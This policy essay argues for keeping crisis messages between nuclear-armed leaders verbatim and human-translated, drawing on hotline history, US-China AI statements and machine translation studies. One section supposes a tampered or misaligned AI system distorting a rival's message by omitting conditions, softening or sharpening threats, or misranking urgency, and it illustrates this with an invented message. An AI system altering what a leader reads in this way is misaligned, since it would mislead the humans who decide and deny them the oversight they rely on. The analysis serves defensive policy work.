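# Keeping crisis messages between national leaders verbatim and free of AI intermediaries

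## How leaders of nuclear-armed states send each other messages in a crisis

A hotline is a standing communications link that two governments reserve for urgent messages between their leaders or the leaders' immediate staffs. The best known has connected Washington and Moscow since August 1963, and the two governments built it to keep an accident or misunderstanding from growing into a nuclear war. Newspapers also call lines between navies or foreign ministries hotlines, so "leader crisis channel" is a more exact name for a link between leaders.

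In Washington, people still translate incoming messages. A language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, could translate them in seconds and give the president a three-line summary instead of three pages. A rule against using such software would require that messages between leaders travel in full, that humans translate them, and that no AI system handles them on the way. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention the messages on which such a decision might be based.

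The message path is every person and machine that handles a message after the sending leader approves it and before the receiving leader reads it. A message arrives verbatim if the receiving leader gets every word the sender approved, both in the original and in a complete translation. Authentication is proof that a message came from the claimed sender and arrived unaltered. An AI intermediary is a machine-learning system in the message path that translates, summarises, rewrites, ranks or authenticates messages.

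### The 1963 link and why it carried text

American and Soviet diplomats signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. Each government took charge of the link on its own territory and promised "prompt delivery to its head of government" of whatever the other side's leader sent. An annex specified teleprinters (machines that print out what someone types at the far end of a telegraph line), a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier for messages between operators and as a backup. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) explains that the link carried no voice and that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, so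 there was no red telephone in the Oval Office.

Officials had considered a telephone. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) concludes that a direct link would clearly help in one case, if a missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. The other side would probably believe a warning, the paper argues, because nobody would plan to start a war with a single weapon and then announce it. In other cases, the paper warns, the other leader might be out of reach, the line might be insecure, interpreting would take time, and a leader might have nothing to offer but general assurances of peaceful intent. The paper also predicts that leaders would bluff in a crisis, and that a direct link would let one demand clarifications the other did not want to give, which could leave both worse informed than before. This last objection applies equally to a teleprinter.

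Two arguments for using text instead of voice recur in later accounts. The first is that people are calmer in writing. Time magazine reported in 1963 that Kennedy thought a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war, and Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told The World's *US Russia hotline celebrates 50th anniversary* (2013) that writing something down tends to take some of the emotion out of it. The second is that leaders on a telephone would depend too much on rapid translation, whereas a telegraph gave them time to read carefully before responding. According to the Arms Control Association, this is why the United States and the Soviet Union decided against voice.

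On this account, the designers considered fast translation dangerous, which bears directly on the use of AI. They had in mind an interpreter working aloud between two anxious men. Software that translates a finished text, which a leader can then read slowly, does not recreate that situation. The precedent supports slow reading but does not by itself rule out machine translation.

### Who writes in which language

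Under the annex, Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington sent its messages in English. Each country therefore had to supply the other with machines in its own alphabet, and Electrospaces (2012), a website about government communications, dates the two shipments of four teleprinter sets to July and August 1963. The memorandum does not say who should translate the messages. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret paper that the Secretary of Defense sent to the president's national security adviser in about 1976 or 1977, made the Pentagon's command centre responsible for translation, with each country still writing in its own language. The arrangement appears to have lasted, since the *DLI-Washington* page of DLIFLC, the US military's language school, describes an intensive ten-week course in Russian-to-English translation for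 the "Presidential Translators" who staff the link today. A panel from several agencies then certifies them.

The receiving side translates each message, so it controls the wording its own leader reads. A government that wants human translators to handle a rival's messages to its president can arrange that without the rival's agreement. It controls only the original wording of the messages it sends, not their translation into Russian.

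### Upgrades and other routes

Miller, in *Nuclear Hotlines*, dates three upgrades to the hotline. A 1971 agreement added satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, in place by 1986, which also let leaders send maps and charts. A dedicated computer network has operated since 1 January 2008. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, say it runs on commercial software, with chat for the operators and email for the formal messages. The email matters most here because a message now arrives as digital text that someone could paste into a language model, whereas a clerk would have had to retype a teleprinter sheet.

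Moscow set up links with Paris in 1966 and London in 1967, and China's leader-level links with Russia and the United States both opened in 1998. India and Pakistan agreed in 2004 on a telephone line between senior foreign ministry officials rather than leaders. Leaders still send less urgent letters through embassies and foreign ministries.

In practice, presidents mostly talk by telephone. TASS, the Russian state news agency, has described direct calls as the recent habit of Russian and American presidents, and RIA Novosti's *Путин и Трамп договорились продолжить личные контакты* (2026) reported such a call between Putin and Trump in October 2026. Electrospaces notes that these conversations, by telephone or video, do not run over the 1963 hotline. It is unclear how active the hotline still is. The Star's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman,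 Dmitry Peskov, denied in November 2024 that it was still active and pointed to a newer protected channel with video. But Moskva 24's *горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают работать* (2026) reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry said in June 2026 that the hotlines between the two countries still work, and the American military still trains translators for the link. Peskov may have meant only that the presidents no longer write to each other over it.

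A rule that covered only written messages would miss calls, the form leaders use most. Other people handle what leaders say on calls too, including interpreters and note-takers. Joel Willett, who served in the White House Situation Room under Obama, recalled in WGCU's *When The President Speaks With A World Leader* (2019) that the Situation Room produced the call transcripts.

### One message, from approval to desk

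The Department of Defense paper is the most detailed public description of how written messages travel. It is about fifty years old and covers only the American end, so describing a message's full path requires combining the steps for an outgoing message with those for an incoming one.

The US president approves the text of an outgoing message, either directly or through the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense or the national security adviser. White House staff send it to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon by secure fax, teletype, telephone or courier. The centre's Deputy Director for Operations then contacts the Situation Room to confirm that the text is authentic and that the president has approved it. After this confirmation, the centre's operators transmit the message in English to operators in Moscow. For an urgent message of two or three sentences, all this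 could take as little as five minutes. The paper called the procedure for getting a message from the Moscow terminal to Brezhnev "unknown", though experience suggested that it was "extremely rapid". The paper could not identify the Soviet translator or anyone who might have shortened the text before Brezhnev saw it.

An incoming message reaches the Pentagon in Russian, and the Deputy Director for Operations alerts the senior watch officer in the Situation Room. A Pentagon translator puts it into English, which had taken about ten minutes for official messages, and the centre sends a copy to the Situation Room, whose staff pass it to the president. *High-Stakes Hotline* (Clavin, 2025) adds that both the Russian original and the English went to the White House. It also says that if a message pointed to imminent disaster, such as an accidental nuclear strike, the team would telephone the gist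 ahead so that the duty officer could brief the president before the formal translation was complete. The piece is a newspaper column that cites no documents, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, though, the American procedure included a human summary for the worst case, and a strict verbatim rule would change that practice.

The two sides had already removed the need to translate messages in six kinds of emergency. A protocol of September 1976, attached to the Pentagon paper, gave each situation a code word and a number. "ATOM 222", for example, meant that missile warning systems had detected unidentified objects and that this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government held the full agreed text in advance, so the operator only had to send the code. This cut transmission time, and no one had to choose words in either language during the emergency. The National Security Archive's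 *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes the agreement as apparently secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

### Five places for an AI system

Nothing in these documents involves AI, but the tasks they describe are ones that software can now do.

| Task | Who does it on the American path | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The president's advisers, before approval | Write or reword the text that the leader then approves |
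| Translation | A translator at the Pentagon terminal | Produce the English that the president reads |
| Summary | The Pentagon team or the duty officer, if they pass on the gist | Shorten the message, or brief the leader on it |
| Sorting by urgency | Nobody, for hotline messages: each one goes to the watch officer at once | Rank leader messages among other calls, letters and warnings |
| Authentication | The Deputy Director for Operations, by checking with the Situation Room; cipher keys on the link itself | Judge whether a text or a caller's voice is genuine |

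Drafting happens before the leader approves a message, so it falls outside the message path defined above, and a drafting tool is not an AI intermediary. Advisers have always drafted leaders' messages. In a passage from his memoirs that Miller quotes, Henry Kissinger recalled that he and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message to Moscow in 1971. Whether a rule should also cover drafting is a separate decision from whether it should protect the message path.

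Sorting messages by priority matters less on a dedicated link than in the offices around it, where staff who handle many lines at once have more reason to want software that does it. For instance, the US defense secretary's communications staff manage a lower-level telephone link with military counterparts in about 25 countries, including Russia and China, according to Electrospaces.

Authentication on the original link depended on physical custody of the key tapes. Each government prepared the tapes that the other needed to decode its messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. If a message decoded properly, someone with the sender's key had sent it. Using an AI system to authenticate a message by whether it sounds like the right person provides much weaker assurance.

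All five tasks raise the same worry. A system that someone has tampered with, or one that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators did not intend, could make a rival look more or less threatening than the rival's own words do. Even a small change can matter. Suppose a leader writes that his forces will respond if a ship crosses a certain line, and the system summarizes this as a threat to respond. The summary omits the condition, which was the way out he was offering. Softening a message is just as dangerous, because a president who reads a softened ultimatum may let the deadline pass.

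### Do hotlines prevent wars?

The value of keeping hotline messages verbatim and free of AI intermediaries depends partly on how much hotlines matter, and nobody has shown that convincingly. A US government narrative printed with the 1963 memorandum says the link "has proved its worth", citing its use in the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. *Call me, maybe*, a report from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, found "high uncertainty about their effectiveness and little empirical evidence". Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a list of when they used the link, so researchers cannot count its successes and failures. They also cannot know how a given crisis would have gone without it.

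The hotline's known record is mixed. Taylor and Bean note that the Soviet military did not use it during a dangerous false alarm in September 1983 to check whether the United States had launched missiles. Leaders have also used it to threaten. Kosygin did so in 1967, Kissinger wrote that the purpose of the 1971 message was "to keep up the pressure", and Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. No government has ever had to try to limit or end a nuclear war, and the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the equipment would not last through a strategic nuclear exchange. Miller, who reports all this, still considers the hotline an insurance policy worth having, which seems fair for something so inexpensive. But this record does not support the claim that hotlines prevent wars, so the case for protecting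 their messages has to rest on the narrower claim that when leaders write to each other, each should be reading what the other wrote.

Taylor and Bean, who study communication, argue that officials and engineers overlook the form and content of hotline messages and what those messages mean to the people exchanging them. Planners of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3, the people and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders) tend to treat a hotline as a neutral channel, and the only problems they recognise are noise and breakdown. Taylor and Bean also point out that governments value hotlines as symbols, for instance to reassure the public or to signal that relations have improved. The mere existence of a link can serve as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step between rivals that reduces misunderstanding without limiting their weapons.

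Part of this criticism supports a verbatim rule. If wording and tone carry meaning, a summary that keeps only the "information" loses some of the message. But the criticism also applies to the rule, which likewise treats communication as a matter of delivering words intact. A leader can read a faithful translation of every word and still draw the wrong conclusion or not believe it. In June 1967, Kosygin received Lyndon Johnson's reassurances but suspected deceit because Israeli forces were not behaving as Johnson's messages had led him to expect.

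## What governments have agreed about human control, and what has been proposed for leader messages

The best-known agreement about AI and nuclear weapons is a single sentence from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that military AI carries potential risks and that both countries should develop it prudently and responsibly.

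### The 2024 affirmation

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting. The Lima sentence is a political statement, and either government could drop it without breaking any law. Biden and Xi did not sign a treaty there, and the sentence does not commit either country to inspections, penalties or a definition of its terms. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, was signed and had a technical annex.

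Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork to five years of talks between American and Chinese experts. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the talks as a "Track II" dialogue, in which participants do not negotiate for their governments. Brookings has an interest in crediting its own meetings, and the two governments had also been talking directly. The White House readout mentions an official dialogue on AI and notes that each country had co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations.

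Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China had never made such a statement before. Washington gained Xi's agreement and gave up little in return, because the Biden administration had already adopted a broader rule for itself three weeks earlier.

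The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi did not mention the radar data, intelligence reports, advice or foreign messages that a leader would have when making that decision. Later in the same White House readout of the Lima meeting, both leaders stress the importance of keeping open a "strategic channel of communication" and call for continued use of diplomatic and military channels. The readout does not connect these channels to AI.

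### The 2026 dialogue and the AI incident channel

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first session took place in September during trade consultations in the United States. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

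Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Item seven establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list, a fact sheet quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), has almost the same wording but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The timing also differs slightly, as the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Xinhua expected it "in November 2026".

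The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, SI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese list does not use it. It is also unclear whether SI and AI cover the same systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) treats SI as Trump's name for AI. But if officials came to use SI only for the most capable systems, an ordinary translation program would count as AI in Beijing but not as SI in Washington. A rule about leader messages would be safer if it avoided both terms and described what the banned software does.

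Few details of the incident channel are public. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said it would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

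Staffing is an open question partly because several ministries have a claim to the subject. Bessent, a finance minister, has led the talks for the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce announced the first AI session, which took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while the United States divides the work among several agencies. An alert about a military system could therefore reach a trade official first.

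The channel's stated purpose is to report incidents involving AI models. It is not a leader crisis channel, although some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and neither government has said that the presidents would use it to write to each other. The two militaries separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and she evaluates them as confidence-building measures. By that standard, they can be useful without being binding, provided that officials on both sides know when to use them.

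### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

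In one interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. All three reach beyond nuclear weapons, so the understanding is broader than the Lima sentence. But it also looks weaker, because an officer who glances at a machine's recommendation and presses a button is "involved", and few people would call that control. Bessent was speaking on television, though, and may not have chosen his words as carefully as a drafter would.

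The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not confirm what Bessent said. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is close to what China said after the September summit. Neither this account nor the longer Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions military decisions. Beijing may think the general principle already covers them, or Bessent may have described a general exchange as a specific agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

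The two Xinhua versions also show how a summary can lose content. In the Chinese text, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence"), while Xi uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese word for AI. The English text leaves out Trump's proposal, so someone who read only that version would not know that he had raised the subject, or that the Chinese version kept each leader's own term for it. Shortening the press report caused no danger, but an official who shortened a leader's message in the same way could remove an offer.

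Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements on energy and nuclear risks. The nuclear language was general and had no specific steps for carrying it out, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

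### What counts as human control

Suppose a rival leader sends the American president a three-page message during a crisis. A language model translates it and summarizes it in three lines, leaving out a condition the other leader had attached to a threat. The president reads the three lines, consults nobody and orders a nuclear strike. The United States would still have kept to the Lima sentence, because a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

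Unlike the Lima sentence, the rule that the Biden administration had adopted for itself in October 2024 may cover messages between leaders. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang 2024) describes a framework that prohibits some uses of AI and does not let agencies apply for waivers. It prohibits using AI to remove a human "in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in a process and can intervene in it, from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A message from the other side's leader could well be critical to informing such a decision. This includes a decision to end nuclear use, since a ceasefire would probably depend on messages between leaders.

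Even so, the framework's requirement for a human in the loop does not exclude AI from the loop. If a duty officer read the model's three lines and carried them to the president, an agency could argue that it had complied, even if the officer knew no Russian and never saw the original. The framework also permits intelligence reports based solely on AI output if they warn the reader. Biden issued it less than three months before he left office, and Liang thought only that some parts of Biden's AI policy might survive the change of president.

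In 2024, Congress used narrower language, declaring that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when officials carry out the president's decisions, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. The declaration does not cover what the president reads before deciding.

| Statement | Who adopted it | What it covers | Does it allow the three-line AI summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
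| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| US framework, October 2024 | The US executive branch, for itself | Informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Perhaps, if a person stays in the loop |
| Congressional policy, 2024 | The US Congress | Executing the president's decision | Yes |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | Military decisions, or only major operations | Yes |

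American officials alone have produced several versions of the principle, and agreement between countries is harder to establish. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reports on confidential discussions among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She found that all five states accept that humans should stay in the loop, but it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by this. All five also see value in using AI to detect threats early, follow a crisis as it unfolds and support decisions. A government can hold both positions if human control means that a person gives the final order, but this is harder if it also means that a person has checked the evidence behind the order.

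Brookings argues for extending the ban on AI starting a nuclear war to cover conventional attacks on nuclear-capable weapons. It cites the Cuban missile crisis, when almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet positions, which might have led to nuclear war. Like the Lima sentence, this proposal concerns who gives an order and would not change what that person has read.

### The nearest proposals to a verbatim rule

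In September 2026 two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published recommendations for their governments. Melanie Sisson is a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang is an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), also a Reuters report, says neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations.

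Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. If a hotline counts as part of those systems, her rule would forbid an autonomous attack on it. But the rule covers only attacks, so it would not stop a government from installing a language model at its own end of the line.

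Jiang proposes explicit red lines: AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and it should never autonomously attack nuclear command systems. The first restates the Lima sentence as a prohibition. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The definition is most relevant to leader messages, because negotiators would have to decide whether control includes the information a leader acts on, and they might well decide that it does not.

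His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Automated cyber defences on one side might respond to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. With a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government that calls an operation accidental admits that its own system failed, whereas one that is still investigating has admitted nothing yet. If a summary changed "under investigation" to "accidental", a later correction could look like a lie. A warning about a malfunctioning AI system is also unsafe to send through another copy of that system, which may have the same fault. Both points favour a verbatim, human-handled message, although Jiang's hotline would connect militaries, not leaders. It would also help only if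 the other side answered, which Chinese officials have sometimes declined to do.

Saltini's recommendation comes closer to banning AI intermediaries. She calls on the nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models into NC3, with a scoring system to decide which models are high-risk. She singles out large language models because they can state false things confidently, attackers can exploit them, and their operators cannot easily find out why they produced a given answer. Saltini wrote in 2023, and the models have become much more accurate since. That weakens her concern about errors more than her concerns about opacity and attack, which matter more on a link that a rival has every reason to tamper with.

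Her moratorium would probably cover the American end of the hotline, because NC3 includes the systems that inform leaders. A language model translating Russian messages at the Pentagon would be an obvious candidate for the ban. But the moratorium depends on the score a model receives, so a simpler translation program might be allowed. A person could still shorten the message, because the moratorium is meant to keep unreliable software out of nuclear systems.

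The Firebreaks project is a partnership of the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners describe the "human in the loop" principle as necessary but abstract, and as unable to prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause in nuclear operations. They plan to write a menu of specific policies, try them out in tabletop exercises for the American case, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work elsewhere. A rule for the message path would fit this menu well because it is narrow and an exercise could test it by giving one team of players full messages and another machine summaries.

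The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for crises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written by three of the institute's staff, urges Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before a crisis. A dependable link and regular practice would support any rule about messages, but they do not determine who translates the messages or how much of the text a leader sees.

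None of these proposals centres on the words that leaders send each other, so a drafter would have to combine several sources to write the rule. Saltini offers an argument for keeping language models out, and Jiang calls for a definition that both sides share. The requirement for human translation comes from American practice on the Moscow link, which may also be a precedent for delivering the original and the English together. The ban on shortening messages has the weakest precedent, because American officers may have telephoned the gist ahead in the most urgent cases.

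### Does the affirmation already protect leader messages?

One could argue that the Lima sentence already implies this rule, so no new one is needed. A president who acts on a machine's version of a message formally makes the decision, but the machine has determined what the president thinks is being decided. On this reading, "human control" would mean very little if software could rewrite the other side's offer. The American framework supports the argument, since the Biden administration covered both informing the president and executing the president's decision in a single prohibition. Sullivan's description of the affirmation as a first step also supports it, because it suggests that he expected others.

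This reading would rule out too much. Radar tracks, satellite images and intelligence assessments also shape what a president believes. If human control of the decision required every important input to be free of AI, governments that use AI for early warning or decision support would be violating it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Reuters cites in its report on Sisson and Jiang, has seen signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. She still counts the affirmation as an important point of agreement between them, which it can be only if it does not prohibit those uses.

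Reading the sentence more broadly would also make it less useful. Two rivals could agree on it because it is short and concerns something neither wanted to do anyway. A foreign ministry can repeat it without asking engineers what it forbids. If Washington announced that the sentence also covered translation software, Beijing could reply that it had agreed to no such thing, and each side would then have reason to doubt what other promises the other thought it had made. The quarrel would be worse because a ban on software is hard to verify inside another government's offices.

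Another objection is that a human decision-maker already protects against bad information, whatever produced it. Brookings describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, saw a warning of five American missiles in September 1983 and judged it false because a real attack would have been much larger. Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew about how a war would start. A president who reads a fluent English version of a Russian message has much less to compare it with, unless somebody also supplies the original and can read it. Petrov's judgement is a reason to keep humans in charge of the decision, but it does not show that they would notice a condition missing from a well-written summary.

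The second reading is therefore the better interpretation of what Biden and Xi agreed. They did not promise anything about messages, so a drafter who cited the affirmation as authority for a verbatim rule would be claiming more than they said. The affirmation can still be a reason for the rule, because if two governments want a human to make the decision, they have an interest in that human reading what the other leader wrote.

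A separate text could also avoid the problem with radar and intelligence. Unlike other inputs, a leader's message is worded by one person for a particular reader, and it is usually short enough for a human to translate in full. The military memorandum on crisis communication that China and the United States promised in September might offer a model or a starting point for a reciprocal rule, though it would bind armed forces and not presidents' offices. A unilateral rule could come sooner, because each government already chooses who translates the messages it receives. Either could keep AI out of that work without renegotiating the Lima sentence.

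## What an AI system in the message path could change

Suppose that during a naval standoff the Russian president sends Washington this invented message, given here in a complete and careful English translation:

> We lost contact with our submarine on Tuesday near your ships. It may have been an accident. If your fleet lets our rescue vessels through by 18:00 Moscow time on Friday, our bombers will stay at their bases. If it does not, we may take measures in response. I would rather not. My staff will answer you at any hour.

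These sixty words contain a condition (the fleet must let the rescue vessels through), a deadline (18:00 Moscow time on Friday) and a hedge (Russia "may" respond). The sender also concedes that the loss may have been an accident and offers to keep his bombers at their bases. An AI intermediary could change what the American president believes about any of these points without writing a sentence that a reviewer would mark as wrong.

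### The same message, altered

Translation is the least obvious way an AI system could change a message. In Russian, the hedge would probably be *можем принять ответные меры*. *Можем* can mean "we may" or "we can", and *ответные меры* can mean measures in response or retaliatory measures. "We can take retaliatory measures" is therefore also a correct translation, but it sounds like a boast about readiness, whereas "we may take measures in response" sounds as if the sender has not yet decided. Similarly, *спасательные суда* can be rescue ships or salvage ships, and a president who reads "salvage" may assume that the crew is dead and that nobody is in a hurry. If the message came from Beijing, the condition might begin with *一旦*, which can mean "if" or "once", and "once your fleet refuses" sounds like a prediction.

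Human translators face the same choices and can also choose badly. Some ambiguities have no right answer. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) traces some errors in Chinese-to-English translation to ambiguity in the Chinese itself. The best a translator can do in such cases is give one reading and note the other. A language model can do this too if asked, but by default it usually returns a single fluent sentence with no sign that there was a choice.

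A summary can change more, even if it contains nothing false. Consider this one: "Moscow has lost contact with a submarine near US ships. It wants its vessels let through by 18:00 on Friday and may respond if refused." It omits the possible accident, the offer about the bombers, the sender's reluctance and the words "Moscow time". Moscow is seven or eight hours ahead of Washington, depending on the season, so a president who took the deadline as local time would miss it by that much.

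Another summary is just as accurate: "Moscow has lost contact with a submarine and accepts that this may have been an accident. It would rather not respond, and its bombers will stay at their bases if rescue vessels get through." It mentions no deadline. A president who read the earlier summary would prepare for a confrontation, while one who read this summary might wait until Monday.

An urgency ranking changes when the president reads a message, even though it doesn't change the wording. Suppose the message arrives at 2 a.m. Friday in Washington. A "medium" rating would be defensible because the tone is polite, nobody has confirmed any deaths, and the sender is offering something. If a duty officer relied on that rating and put the message in the 8 a.m. folder, the president would have two or three hours to decide and get an order to the fleet, instead of eight or nine.

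### Urgency ratings in thirty languages

The closest published test of this last problem, *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026), concerns disasters rather than diplomacy. It reports two experiments. In the first, four freely downloadable models translated COVID-19 texts between English and 30 other languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos scored the results from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. As a rule of thumb, they treat a score above 40 as good enough for following a situation and above 50 as good enough for wider communication.

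The best scores for translation into English were 53.5 from Russian and 48.8 from Chinese. The best scores out of English were only 32.7 into Russian and 33.5 into Chinese. One model, X-ALMA, scored 53.5 from Russian into English and 2.9 from English into Russian. A hotline carries messages both ways, and a good score in one direction is little evidence of how well a system translates in the other.

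The second experiment dealt with urgency. The researchers chose 100 one-sentence disaster scenarios generated by ChatGPT and used a small translation model to translate them into 29 other languages. Eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, rated half the scenarios in English and half in their own language, on a six-step scale from not urgent to critical. Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, rated the scenarios in all 30 languages.

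Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that the students' ratings were similar across languages but the model's were not. Llama rated one gas leak as critical in English, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. It gave a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages.

The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks. For each scenario, one student rated the English sentence and a different student rated the translation, so differences between people are mixed up with differences between languages. The percentages the paper gives for people and for the model also don't match the halves of the chart where they should appear, so either the percentages or the halves must be swapped. Until this is cleared up, the individual examples are better evidence than the percentages.

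The Chinese version of the gas leak example keeps the words for "must immediately" but calls the gas *大气*, which normally means the atmosphere. Llama may have rated it lower because the sentence no longer made sense, which would be a translation failure rather than a failure to judge urgency. Ticona and Anastasopoulos note that translating everything into English before ranking it would not solve the problem, because any translation mistakes would carry over into the ranking.

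Little of this applies directly to messages between Washington, Moscow and Beijing. The models were small and already dated, the scenarios contained no conditions or veiled threats, and none of the human raters worked in Russian or Chinese. A current frontier model would very likely be more consistent. But the method is still useful, because an office could give a system the same message in two languages and check whether the rating changes. If it tested a ranking tool only in English, it would not know how the tool ranks messages written in Russian.

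### How machines compare with professional translators

The best evidence on translation comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where bilingual raters mark errors in human and machine translations of the same texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that, from English into Russian, the professional human translation scored 70.5 out of 100 and the best machine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.4. From English into Chinese, the human translation scored 82.1 and the best machine 88.4.

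These results are part of a trend. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) compiled earlier WMT results and found that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three they could check for 2024.

| Year | Direction | Rank of the professional translation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | Kim and colleagues |
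| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | Kim and colleagues |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | Kim and colleagues |
| 2025 | English to Russian | 10th of 19 | Kocmi and colleagues |
| 2025 | English to Chinese | 11th of 19 | Kocmi and colleagues |

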